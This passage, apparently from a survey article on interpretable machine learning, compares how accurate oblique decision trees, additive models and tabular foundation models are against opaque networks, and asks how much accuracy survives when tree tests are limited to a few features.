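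Images are the usual counterexample. A single pixel means almost nothing, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that trees are unsuitable for such inputs because they would need too many leaves. Images do not refute Rudin's claim, because it is about structured data and does not cover raw pixels.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that trees with one feature per test also cannot outperform networks on very large tabular data sets with poorly defined features. It also points out that additive models lose accuracy when many features interact. The parity function from earlier is an extreme case. If all inputs are equally likely, no single feature or pair of features helps predict the parity of three or more, so an EBM could do no better than guessing, while an oblique tree that tests the sum of the features would compute it exactly.

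Foundation models challenge a claim made in 2019 more directly, because they perform best on ordinary tables of modest size. According to Codesota, 36 of the 51 data sets in TabArena are small. How much this matters depends on the size of the accuracy gap and on the application. An error rate 2 percentage points higher means 20,000 more mistakes in a million automatic decisions. But a doctor who sees a few hundred patients and can catch some of a readable model's errors by reading it may still make better decisions with that model.

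To make foundation models easier to inspect, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of training labels. On 55 data sets, the modified models did about as well as existing foundation models. A user can see which training examples determined a prediction if the weight falls on only a few of them. But an opaque network still determines which examples count as similar. As with the tree on top of LeNet's activations, one can read the last step but not the features it uses.

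### How much of the gain survives sparse tests

All of DTSemNet's scores in this section come from trees whose tests can use every feature. On MNIST, such a tree beats CART by more than 10 points, but each of its tests has 780 weights. To judge how accurate a readable oblique tree can be, we need scores for trees whose tests have only a few weights each.

The small data sets provide some indirect evidence. Six of the 14 have at most six features, so their oblique tests are short whether or not training makes them sparse. On these six, DTSemNet beats the better of CART and CRO-DT by 4.3 points on average, with a lead of 12.4 points on Balance Scale and none on the two easiest sets. On the other eight, it leads by 7.4 points on average, or 4.4 without Optical Recognition. Apart from that one data set, oblique tests have about the same advantage with few features as with many. This is encouraging,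 but it does not show that a tree for 60 features could leave most of them out of each test.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested the effect of sparsity on Fashion MNIST. After training had removed about 70% of the weights, their trees were still about ten points more accurate than axis-aligned trees, but the tests at the nodes remained far too long to read.

The trees by Carbonnel and colleagues, with two simple conditions per node, are close to the other extreme. Their main advantage over ordinary trees was smaller size rather than higher accuracy.

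*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* adds a penalty on the absolute weights to its soft tree and then simplifies the hardened tree. The strongest of three penalties reduced accuracy. With the weakest, the program could set weights of up to about a tenth of the test's bias to zero with little effect on accuracy. Simplification also removed many nodes that no input could reach, which made the tree easier to read without reducing accuracy. But these data have only two features, so we can't infer from this experiment what happens when a test has to drop 60 of 64 features.

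A direct experiment would limit DTSemNet to two, three or five features per test and measure its accuracy at each limit. On Optical Recognition, the better axis-aligned tree scores 65.2%, and a tree that can use all 64 features in every test scores 93.3%. None of these studies measured how much of that 28-point gap a tree with three features per test would close.
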